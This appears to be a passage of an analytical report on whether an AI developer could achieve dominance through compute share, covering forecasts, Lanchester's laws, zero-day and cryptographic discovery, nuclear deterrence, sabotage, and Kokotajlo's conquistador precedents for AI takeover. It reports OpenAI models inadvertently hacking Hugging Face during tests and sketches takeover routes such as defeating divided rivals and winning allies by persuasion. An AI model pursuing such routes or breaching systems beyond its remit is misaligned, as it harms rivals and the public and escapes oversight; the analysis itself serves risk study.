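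Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag differently. He counted back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind on its release in November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Lags measured at release are therefore shorter than the average over time.

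On the same measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. These are a few selected releases, but they show no sign that China's falling share of compute has lengthened the delay.

Other tests show a wider gap. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026, basing 60 percent of it on private questions or answers, the best open-weight model fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Developers can't train on questions they haven't seen, which may explain part of the change, though the revision also replaced several tests. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall cyberattack score of 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary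 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of their tests, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. A follower can be three months behind in general ability and much further behind in a skill that matters for conflict.

### How small fleets stay close

Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese labs have 100 to 200 megawatts each, apart from ByteDance, which has much more. At 5 gigawatts, Anthropic would have at least 25 times as much power as any of them except ByteDance. But he also estimates that the main training stage of Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, so a lab with relatively little compute can train a large model. It doesn't have enough compute, however, for the research that comes first, which Patel thinks uses about half of the leading labs' compute.

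The smaller lab can get some of that research free of charge, from publications and from the outputs of stronger models. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, while OpenAI used perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 150 for GPT-5. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, ordinary progress over that time accounts for a factor of only about 2.3. Good engineering or copying from stronger models could account for much of the rest. But the figure for GPT-5 is speculative, so the true difference in compute may be much smaller.

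This weakens the inference that a developer with a small share of compute can build highly capable models. The Chinese results show that a developer with few chips can follow closely while others do expensive research and sell access to the results. They don't show that it could take the lead or keep up with a leader that hid its work. Patel thinks the difference in compute doesn't matter much right now but expects more compute to go into training as AI takes over research.

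### What the present leads are worth

A developer with 15 percent of the world's compute would have to use it 5.7 times as efficiently as its rivals to match all of them pooled. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that takes a lead of almost a year. The measured lags of 93 days and seven months are worth factors of only about 1.6 and 2.8. The developer would also need that lead over its strongest rival, not just over the Chinese labs, and Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that rankings from the same month disagree about which is ahead.

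The lead may be longer than public models show. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Patel says the American labs are already holding back their best models, and asks why a company in a rapid takeoff wouldn't keep its best model six months ahead of anything it sold. Adding six months to Kimi's 93 days gives a lead of about nine months, worth a factor of 3.8, which would more than offset having only a quarter of the compute. But a rival such as OpenAI would presumably have private models too.

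Theories of dominance also assume abilities that no existing AI system has. Davidson's argument begins with AI that can replace human workers, but Dwarkesh Patel, who expects very rapid change, thinks today's models are far from fully automating a white-collar job. With current models, even 60 percent of the world's compute might not let its owner dominate anyone. The absence of dominance today is therefore weak evidence about whether Google's quarter or the American majority would be enough with much stronger AI.

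### Dylan Patel's forecast for 2028

Dylan Patel forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will together control most usable compute by the end of 2028. His reasoning starts with what they can afford. A megawatt of AI compute costs about $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A company that earns less from the same chips makes more money by renting them to Anthropic or OpenAI than by using them itself. Patel says the two companies are taking about a third of the compute added worldwide in 2026, and he expects them to take 40 to 50 percent in 2027.

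He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028. Older, less efficient chips add little to the total. On his figures, the two companies would get about 32 of the first 80 gigawatts. To hold half of the 150 gigawatts added over the three years, they would need about 43 of the last 70, or 60 percent. That would continue the trend, but they would fall short of half if the trend slowed much.

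Epoch AI's own illustration, which it calls naïve, gives a lower share. It assumes that the two companies' share of the world's compute grows by a third each year. They probably used 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025, so they would reach 36 to 47 percent by the end of 2028.

Patel names several things that could stop the trend. If the two companies tried to buy 70 or 80 percent of new compute, they might have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt, and he isn't sure that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell them that much. Companies that build data centres before finding a customer, as Meta and SpaceX do, can hold out for a high price or keep the chips. Rules that delay the release of the best models would reduce the two companies' income, and so their ability to outbid others. Local bans on data centres would make compute scarcer and more expensive for everyone.

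In the forecast, China has at most 30 gigawatts in 2028, much of it from weaker domestic chips. Dwarkesh Patel inferred that the leading American lab might then have more compute than all of China would have a year later. Dylan Patel agreed, provided nothing slows the American labs. He thought China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029 alone, equivalent to perhaps 20 gigawatts of American chips.

Even if the forecast comes true, two companies that compete for the same chips, customers and researchers would hold the majority between them. With a little over a quarter of the world's compute each, either would need to be nearly three times as efficient as all its rivals to match them combined, and the largest of those rivals would be the other company. Only a merger, a lasting alliance or a government order like the one in *AI 2027* would combine their shares. The owners of the hardware they rent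 could also give one company an advantage by renewing its leases and not the other's.

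## Models of conflict and evidence on offensive advantage

A company or country that can't outproduce its rivals combined might still beat them in a conflict, either because it has better weapons or because it can fight them one at a time. How much better the weapons must be depends on how the two sides fight. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the classic equations for this in 1914.

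### Lanchester's two laws

Lanchester compared hand-to-hand fighting with fighting at a distance. With swords, each soldier fights one enemy at a time, so a larger army can't use all its soldiers at once. An army's strength is then its numbers multiplied by the effectiveness of each soldier, which is Lanchester's linear law. With guns, every soldier can fire at any enemy, so the larger army directs more fire at each opponent. If the armies have A and B soldiers, who put enemies out of action at rates α and β, their losses are

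dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

During the battle, αA² and βB² both shrink at the rate 2αβAB, so the difference between them stays constant. The side that starts with the larger quantity still has soldiers left when the other has none. An army's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is Lanchester's square law.

Under the linear law, a side needs an advantage in effectiveness equal to the required efficiency ratio for its share of the total numbers to match its opponents. Under the square law, it needs an advantage equal to the square of that ratio.

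| Share of total numbers | Effectiveness needed, linear law | Effectiveness needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 81 |
| 25 percent | 3 | 9 |
| One third | 2 | 4 |
| 40 percent | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 60 percent | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Some military analysts use an exponent of 1.5, halfway between the two laws, which gives 5.2 for a side with a quarter of the total.

Under the square law, having fewer soldiers is a severe handicap, but an army benefits from catching its opponents divided. Suppose one side has 0.4 of all the soldiers, its opponents have 0.6, and all soldiers are equally effective. If the opponents unite, they win, because 0.6² is 0.36 and 0.4² is 0.16. They have √0.20, or about 0.45 of the original total, left.

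If the opponents are instead three sides of 0.2 that fight in turn, each has a strength of only 0.04. The larger army's strength falls from 0.16 to 0.12, then 0.08 and then 0.04, so it defeats all three and has √0.04, or 0.2, left. Under the linear law, dividing the opponents would make no difference. The larger army would lose 0.2 to each of the first two and have nothing left for the third.

The number of opponents matters too. Two armies of 0.3 that fought the army of 0.4 one at a time would defeat it, since their combined strength is 0.18 and its strength is 0.16. In general, a side can defeat *n* equal opponents one at a time if its share of the total is above 1/(1 + √*n*), which is 41 percent for two opponents, 37 percent for three and about 21 percent for fifteen. A leader with 25 percent that fought fifteen rivals with 5 percent each in this way would beat them all and have about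 16 percent of the original total left.

### Why compute is not an army

For a contest in research, the required efficiency ratio is a better guide than the square law. The square law describes armies that destroy each other's forces, but a developer that builds a better model destroys none of its rivals' hardware, and they can use that hardware to catch up. The law also holds only because each soldier can fire at any enemy, and nothing comparable makes a fleet of chips worth the square of its size.

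In some ways the equations understate what a leader could do with AI. A single software flaw can expose every rival that uses the software, so the leader could attack them all at once. Battles also shrink even the winning army, whereas a leader that seized a rival's data centres intact would gain compute. After its first such victory, the side with 0.4 of the compute would have 0.6, which is a majority.

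The example still shows that a side with 40 percent can lose to united opponents and beat divided ones, even if nobody's numbers or weapons change. Rivals who understand this have good reason to unite before the first fight, as some historical coalitions did.

### How attack and defence change with scale

In Lanchester's equations, each side's effectiveness is fixed. But the balance between attack and defence can shift as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that in ground invasions and in the search for software flaws, more investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

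In an invasion, a defender with few troops has to leave parts of its border weakly held, and the attacker can mass its forces at one of them. By an old rule of thumb, the attacker needs three times the defender's forces at the point where it breaks through. It can't reach that ratio anywhere once the defender has as many troops along the whole front as can usefully fight there.

The search for software flaws works in much the same way. An attacker wants "zero days", flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. A flaw is of no use to the attacker if the defender has found it too. Let N be the number of flaws, and let A and D be the efforts of attacker and defender, measured in the number of flaws each would expect to find. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the attacker can expect to end up with

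zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If there are 100 flaws, the attacker might find 30 and the defender 50. The defender will then have found about half of the attacker's 30, which leaves about 15 that only the attacker knows. The table shows the result for three attackers. The weakest puts in a third of the defender's effort, which corresponds to a leader with 25 percent of the world's compute against rivals who pool the other 75 percent. The strongest puts in three times the defender's effort, which corresponds to a leader with 75 percent.

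| Defender's effort | Zero days with a third of the effort | Zero days with equal effort | Zero days with three times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 30 | 7 | 21 | 63 |
| 50 | 8 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker's chances of success don't jump when its effort passes the defender's. An attacker with far fewer resources still finds some flaws that the defender has missed, and one may be enough to get in. But if the defender finds every flaw, even an attacker with three times the resources has none to exploit. How close the defender is to finding every flaw can therefore matter more to an attacker than the attacker's own share of compute.

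The model assumes that the number of flaws is fixed, but developers add new ones with every release. Defenders must find flaws faster than developers add them, and must also install the fixes. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. They therefore consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but expect defenders to benefit if the tools become good enough to find most flaws.

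In the model, the defender is everyone with an interest in fixing the software. Rivals who would never share their research still protect one another when they publish fixes for programs they all use. A leader that found a flaw first could instead fix its own systems without disclosing the flaw.

### Break-ins and cryptographic weaknesses in 2026

AI models can already break into real companies. During tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was one of several such breaches, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By September, OpenAI had rated its Astra model's cybersecurity ability as "critical". Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity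 abilities to trusted testers at first.

Getting into one company's network is much easier than disabling a country's armed forces, which keep many of their most important systems off the internet. The Hugging Face incident also shows a danger to the attacker, because a government whose AI attacks targets nobody chose could start a conflict before it is ready.

Weaknesses in cryptography could matter more, because banks, governments and software companies around the world rely on the same few algorithms. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key.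 Neither attack affected any system in use.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed but called the discovery new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

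The size of AI's offensive advantage may depend on compute. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

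One reason is that AI makes attempts cheap. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, compares the cost of people and machines. Half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Using the agents can be worthwhile even if each of their ideas is far less likely to work than the mathematicians' idea, as long as testing is cheap.

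If every attempt has the same small chance of success, a side's chance of finding a weakness first equals its share of all the attempts. A leader that makes 25 percent of the attempts has a 25 percent chance, and one that makes 60 percent has a 60 percent chance. More compute improves the odds steadily, with no jump at half. Anthropic probably used 7 to 10 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so a developer doesn't need close to a majority to find a weakness that concerns governments.

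### How long a discovery stays useful

The value of finding a weakness first depends on how soon others find and repair it. Suppose a leader makes 25 percent of all attempts to find weaknesses and needs a year on average to find a particular one. Its rivals together make three times as many attempts, so if the leader finds the weakness first, one of them will find it four months later on average. If the leader made 60 percent of the attempts and still needed a year, its rivals would take 18 months. A larger share therefore makes the leader more likely to find a weakness first and gives it more time before a rival finds the same one.

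OpenAI and Anthropic both found weaknesses within a few months, but did not say whether they were the same weaknesses. The two American companies had similar resources, and each kept the other from having a clear monopoly. They also warned in their joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones.

Repair is slower. Private talks between the companies and the government began in the summer, and on 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years' time but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Even the companies that found the weaknesses will therefore need months to protect themselves, and less prepared organisations will probably take much longer. New encryption also can't protect messages that an attacker has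 already recorded.

If the companies had kept quiet and found a practical way to use the weaknesses, they might have had a year or more to exploit them. That would be a serious but temporary advantage. To keep it, an attacker would have to find new weaknesses as fast as others repaired the old ones. An attacker that found four usable weaknesses a year, each lasting six months, would have two at any given time.

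A temporary advantage can still have permanent effects. An attacker that could read its rivals' communications for six months might steal their best models and research, and repairing the flaw wouldn't undo the theft. Rivals can also steal from the discoverer. According to VandeHei, one fear among American intelligence officials was that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption.

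Defenders can use the same time to get ahead. In an August 2026 letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the signatories predicted more frequent and more complicated AI attacks, but argued that AI already gives defenders new ways to repair weaknesses that have built up over years. In the terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, they hoped to get through the stage that favours attackers before most attackers could exploit it.

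### Nuclear retaliation

An attacker that could enter most of a rival's computer systems would still face the threat of nuclear retaliation. Even a few warheads launched in response can make the attack a disaster for the attacker, so it must stop nearly every warhead. If the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the rest, the chance of stopping all 200 is only 13 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require a 99.95 percent chance for each warhead.

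An attack on the systems that carry launch orders might stop every weapon at once or none. The attacker couldn't rehearse it on the real systems without risking discovery. Better AI could make such an attack more likely to work, but the attacker would still have to risk its own cities on software it had never fully tested.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks the military advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He suggests that better sensors and targeting could greatly improve missile defence, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

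A formula that Garfinkel and Dafoe use for missile attacks on a warship gives a rough idea of what this would take. Let A be the number of attacking missiles and D the number of interceptors, spread evenly among them. Let P be the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits its target. Then

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose that a country retaliates with 200 missiles, each interceptor works half the time, interceptors fail independently, and every missile that isn't intercepted hits. With two interceptors per missile, an average of 50 missiles get through. With ten, the average is 0.2. Thousands of interceptors per missile would therefore be far more than enough, if factories could build them. But failures might not be independent. A decoy that fooled one interceptor might fool them all, and then adding more would not help.

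If missiles and interceptors both double, the expected number of hits also doubles. A nuclear state therefore keeps its ability to retaliate as long as it can expand its forces in step with a leader's defences.

Nuclear forces change slowly. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class should then serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly sped up the search for ways to defeat these weapons, a country might not be able to modify its forces in time, and it isn't clear that any modification would work.

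Generous and colleagues think a wider variety of weapons would be safer. The United States has developed many weapons that it never deployed and that don't share the weaknesses of its present forces, and AI could help find more. They argue that the country could probably always threaten an attacker with unacceptable damage if it constantly renewed its options. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race. Deterrence would also fail if the victim couldn't tell who had attacked it.

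Nobody can yet show which side is right. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes weapons that don't exist, while Generous and colleagues assume that governments will prepare for a threat before they know what it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. A leader would have to disarm every hostile nuclear state, since defeating only one would leave the leader exposed to the others.

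Nuclear weapons protect against conquest better than against economic decline. A country whose share of world output fell from 20 percent to 1 percent without any attack would have no obvious moment at which to threaten nuclear war. Davidson's peaceful route to dominance could therefore leave a rival's weapons intact but of little use. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally lack this protection against conquest by a country with a military lead.

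### Sabotage before dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that rivals could sabotage a project nearing dominance before its leader was able to disarm them. Rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, a state would hesitate to bid for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

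A majority of the world's compute would give a leader little protection, since large data centres are hard to hide. If sabotage destroyed half of the leader's chips and none of its rivals', the efficiency it needs relative to theirs would double. For a leader that started with 60 percent of the world's compute, that ratio would rise from 0.67 to 1.33. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, making up for the loss would take an extra 4.6 months of lead.

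The threat of sabotage could also change a state's reasons for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice as advocates of racing see it. A state does best if it races alone, next best if both sides hold back, worse if both race, and worst if only its rival races, so it should race whatever its rival does. If sabotage made racing alone worse than mutual restraint, a state would do better to hold back as long as its rival did too. It would still do better to race if its rival raced, so the threat makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

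Rivals can carry out the threat in time only if they know when a project is close to dominance. Satellites can detect data centres but not better algorithms. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could make only a rough estimate of the company's speed-up, and a foreign intelligence service might know much less. If progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, a government might have only weeks to decide whether the danger was real.

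Sabotage also does less lasting damage than nuclear retaliation. An attack can destroy chips and power equipment, but the developer still has its methods and can keep copies of its models elsewhere. A leader that expected only a few months' delay might accept the risk of attack. Repeated attacks could delay it longer, but each would give it more reason to hide its work, spread out its data centres and retaliate.

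A physical attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, which they define as risks of at least 100 million deaths or comparable harm. They think such a war is especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They still prefer cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, to racing.

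Leaders can use sabotage too, and the American models' large lead over China's Kimi K3 in cyberattack tests suggests that leaders may be better at it. If both sides relied on cyberattacks alone, sabotage might widen the leader's advantage. Followers would then need a threat that didn't depend on matching the leader's software, such as missiles that could reach the leader's data centres.

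## Historical conquests by small forces and coalitions that stopped stronger powers

In theory, a side with 40 percent of the total strength can defeat divided rivals one at a time. Some historical conquerors started with far less. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo described three Spanish and Portuguese expeditions that achieved their aims against much larger and richer states. He was responding to the belief that an AI could take over only once it was stronger than the rest of the world combined. He isn't a historian, and his summaries came from Wikipedia. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

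### Three small expeditions

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. On the way to its capital, Tenochtitlan, he gained allies who resented Aztec rule. He took the emperor hostage and governed through him, but in 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards and drove them out with heavy losses. The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala, an independent state that had fought the Aztecs for decades, though Kokotajlo describes it as a city that was thinking about rebelling. From there they organised a wider uprising, and Tenochtitlan fell in 1521.

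Kokotajlo doesn't think the Spaniards' technological advantage over the Aztecs was overwhelming, even though they had steel, horses and guns and the Aztecs had none. The guns took so long to reload that the Spaniards fought mostly with swords, and many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spaniards were nearly wiped out several times.

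How much disease helped Cortés is disputed. Some of Kokotajlo's readers thought that epidemics had ruined Aztec society before Cortés had to fight it. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had reached the capital, and that it killed his native allies as well as his enemies. It harmed the Spaniards less, since many had survived smallpox as children and were immune. Kokotajlo wondered whether the disease helped the Spaniards to dominate their allies after the victory.

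Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a devastating plague. The emperor had just defeated his brother and agreed to meet the Spaniards, who claimed to come in peace. They killed his retinue, took him hostage and gave orders through him for months before murdering him. Pizarro then allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through a new emperor, Manco Inca. Manco later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and did not fully control the region until 1572.

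The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing its most important ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. Like them, he exploited local conflicts to find allies. Plague played no part in his success, and some of his enemies had more cannons, although Portuguese ships, armour and guns were better in some respects. He failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, so an important route stayed open to his competitors, although Kokotajlo writes that he had completed the plan by then. He never tried to conquer the empires behind the ports.

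Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these results. He thinks 500 local warriors wouldn't have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice at this kind of conquest. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Their opponents had no such experience and often misjudged them. An AI, or people advised by one, might likewise win with a moderate advantage in planning and persuasion, without a spectacular new weapon.

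### Counting the allies

Cortés landed with a tiny minority of the troops, but his side may have outnumbered the Aztecs by the final battle. Kokotajlo says the initial force was about a thousandth the size of Tenochtitlan's, though his figures for the final battle imply between a 160th and a 600th. In that battle, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies fought 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so Cortés's side had between 21 and 72 percent of the combined forces. These estimates are too rough to show which side was larger, but the Spaniards were only about 1 percent of their own army.

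The allies also had their own aims. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cited the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* in arguing that Mexico's peoples were hostile to one another and looked for partners against the strongest local power. On this view, a coalition brought down a dominant state when Tenochtitlan fell. That still leaves unexplained how one of the coalition's smallest members ended up in charge.

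Much of the written evidence about the conquest of the Aztec Empire comes from the Spanish. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish authors presented the conquest as a just war and depicted the native population as childlike to excuse Spanish brutality. Writers with those motives had little reason to give their native allies full credit.

Kokotajlo's own model allows for this, because it treats a military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror persuades people to obey. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, and people join the contender they expect others to join. A conqueror can therefore begin with almost nothing, provided it has a majority, or close to one, by the decisive fight. The equivalent for a company with 10 percent of the world's AI compute would be to recruit other companies or a government before confronting anyone who could stop it.

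Pizarro needed fewer allies at first because he captured the ruler whom the Inca state obeyed. Albuquerque is probably the best example of someone winning while weaker overall, but his aims were also the most limited. None of the three achieved anything like the complete domination within a few years that Bostrom describes. In Mexico, the Spaniards ruled for a long time through local elites and existing tribute systems, and the Tlaxcalans kept a privileged position.

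### The coalitions against Napoleon and the Axis

Napoleon's defeat is the usual example of weaker states uniting against a conqueror, but it took more than two decades of war. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, counts five British-led coalitions against France between 1793 and 1815. France had fewer resources than its opponents combined and still beat them repeatedly. It had learned to raise mass armies, and Prussia didn't adapt its army in response until nearly the end of the wars. France could also move troops quickly between fronts, while its opponents were divided by old quarrels over territory.

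Political scientists disagree about why the coalitions kept failing. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argue that between 1798 and 1812 most states either avoided conflict with Napoleon or accepted rewards for cooperating, and united against him only after his disaster in Russia. Whiteneck replies that most of them fought first and submitted after losing. Austria made peace after Austerlitz, Prussia after Jena and Russia after Friedland. But defeat doesn't explain every failure. Russia abandoned a coalition in 1800 under an erratic tsar, and a dispute over Poland helped break up the same alliance.

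Whiteneck argues that whether a state like Austria joined a coalition against France depended on Britain. He ranks Austria's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), assuming that France threatens to punish resistance. Without active British help, staying out ranks 2 and joining ranks 1. If Britain supplies money, ships and troops, staying out falls to 1 and joining rises to 4. Whiteneck chose these rankings to fit the history, so they illustrate his explanation but can't test it. If he is right, an AI leader with 25 percent of world compute should worry more about one rival with 30 percent than about fifteen with 5 percent each, because the large rival can make it safe for others to join a coalition.

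The coalition that defeated the Axis powers formed faster, largely because the Axis attacked its future members. The Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in 1939 and went to war with it only after Germany invaded in June 1941. The United States entered the war after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. A leader that outgrew its rivals peacefully would not give them an attack to unite against.

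### How often balancing fails

These two wars fit balance-of-power theory. According to its main modern version, no state comes to dominate a system of several states because the others act to stop any state that gets close. They can form alliances (external balancing), and they can build up their own strength or copy the leader's methods (internal balancing).

Most of the evidence that coalitions stop stronger powers comes from modern Europe. The article *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) and the book *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) examine earlier or non-European systems. The book's introduction describes eight studies, covering systems such as Assyria, Rome, ancient India and ancient China, in which the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

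Rivals might unite too late for several reasons. Every threatened state gains if someone stops the leader, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. States may not know which power is the real threat, and an alliance against one power can help another. The leader can buy off some rivals while it attacks the rest. Rivals may also struggle to copy the leader's methods, because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people inside it.

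AI companies face all of these problems. A company that could copy a leader's methods might refuse to share its own research, and a government worried about China might hesitate to restrain the American company in the lead.

Qi's *Balancing in Ancient China* examines why coalitions checked the powerful kingdoms of Wei and Qi but failed against Qin, which conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE. Coalitions have to stop every would-be conqueror, because only one needs to succeed. If they had an 80 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping five in a row would be only 33 percent.

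States also have to see a leading power as a threat before they unite against it. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the last five centuries states often united against the strongest land power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power. The stronger the leading sea power was, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers wanting access to markets more than they wanted other great powers' territory. An AI leader that sold its services widely might therefore provoke less resistance than one that kept them to itself, but selling them would also spread its technology.

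Support for a leading power can shift suddenly. ACOUP's *The Status Quo Coalition* (2023) argues that states have reason to oppose such a power as long as they can contain it. Once they can't, each does better by joining the leader and keeping some autonomy as a client. If the leader later weakens, they turn against it just as fast, as the Assyrian empire's subjects did in the late seventh century BCE. On this view, the political threshold for dominance is the point at which the other states stop believing they could win together. The leader could reach it with 35 percent of world compute if the others distrust one another, or with 70 percent if they don't.

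Kaufman and colleagues' evidence against balance-of-power theory includes regional dominance that falls well short of control over every rival. They count a system as hierarchical once one state controls most of it, so Rome qualifies even though the Parthian Empire remained independent. A review discussed in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) concludes that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory but might be compatible with a weak version. States often resist a rising power, but their resistance may not preserve a balance.

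### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States could make atomic bombs. It had 100 percent of the world's nuclear weapons and the largest economy, yet it didn't come to rule the world. The simplest explanation is that it had very few bombs. The book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* gives these figures.

| Year | American nuclear warheads |
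|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII* cites a 1945 Army Air Forces study that estimated it would take at least 39 atomic bombs to destroy the Soviet war machine. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) gives a later estimate of about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union. The United States had fewer than 39 bombs until 1948, and fewer than 400 throughout its nuclear monopoly.

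The United States would also have had trouble using its atomic bombs. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and those bombers needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In a simulated attack ordered by General Curtis LeMay, who took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, no crew hit its target. The typical error was almost two miles, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb.

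Another explanation is the size of the Soviet army, which had about 175 divisions. In March 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten against an attack in Europe. American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun most of the continent in two to six months. Even with a nuclear monopoly, they expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry for a long time and then raise a large army to finish the war, much as in the Second World War.

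Domestic politics and choice mattered too. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home. President Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and hoped for a while that nations might agree to control them jointly. His government proposed this in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies as a precedent for AI. Truman also said he prayed he would never have to use the bomb again, but that he would if necessary.

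It's hard to say how much this restraint explains, because Truman never had the option of a quick and easy victory. If he had had a thousand reliable weapons and the Soviet army had been small, his refusal to conquer anyone would be much better evidence of how a government behaves with a decisive advantage.

The monopoly did have some influence. Soviet leaders privately feared an American nuclear attack if war broke out, and they avoided direct confrontation for years. They blockaded West Berlin in 1948 but left the air routes open, and they backed down when an Allied airlift kept the city supplied. According to the chapter, however, there is little direct evidence that they considered the bomb in their decisions during the blockade.

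The monopoly also gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry. As soon as the war ended, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Its successful test in 1949 surprised even American forecasters who had roughly predicted the date, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. An AI leader may be just as unsure how long its lead will last, and could wait too long to use it.

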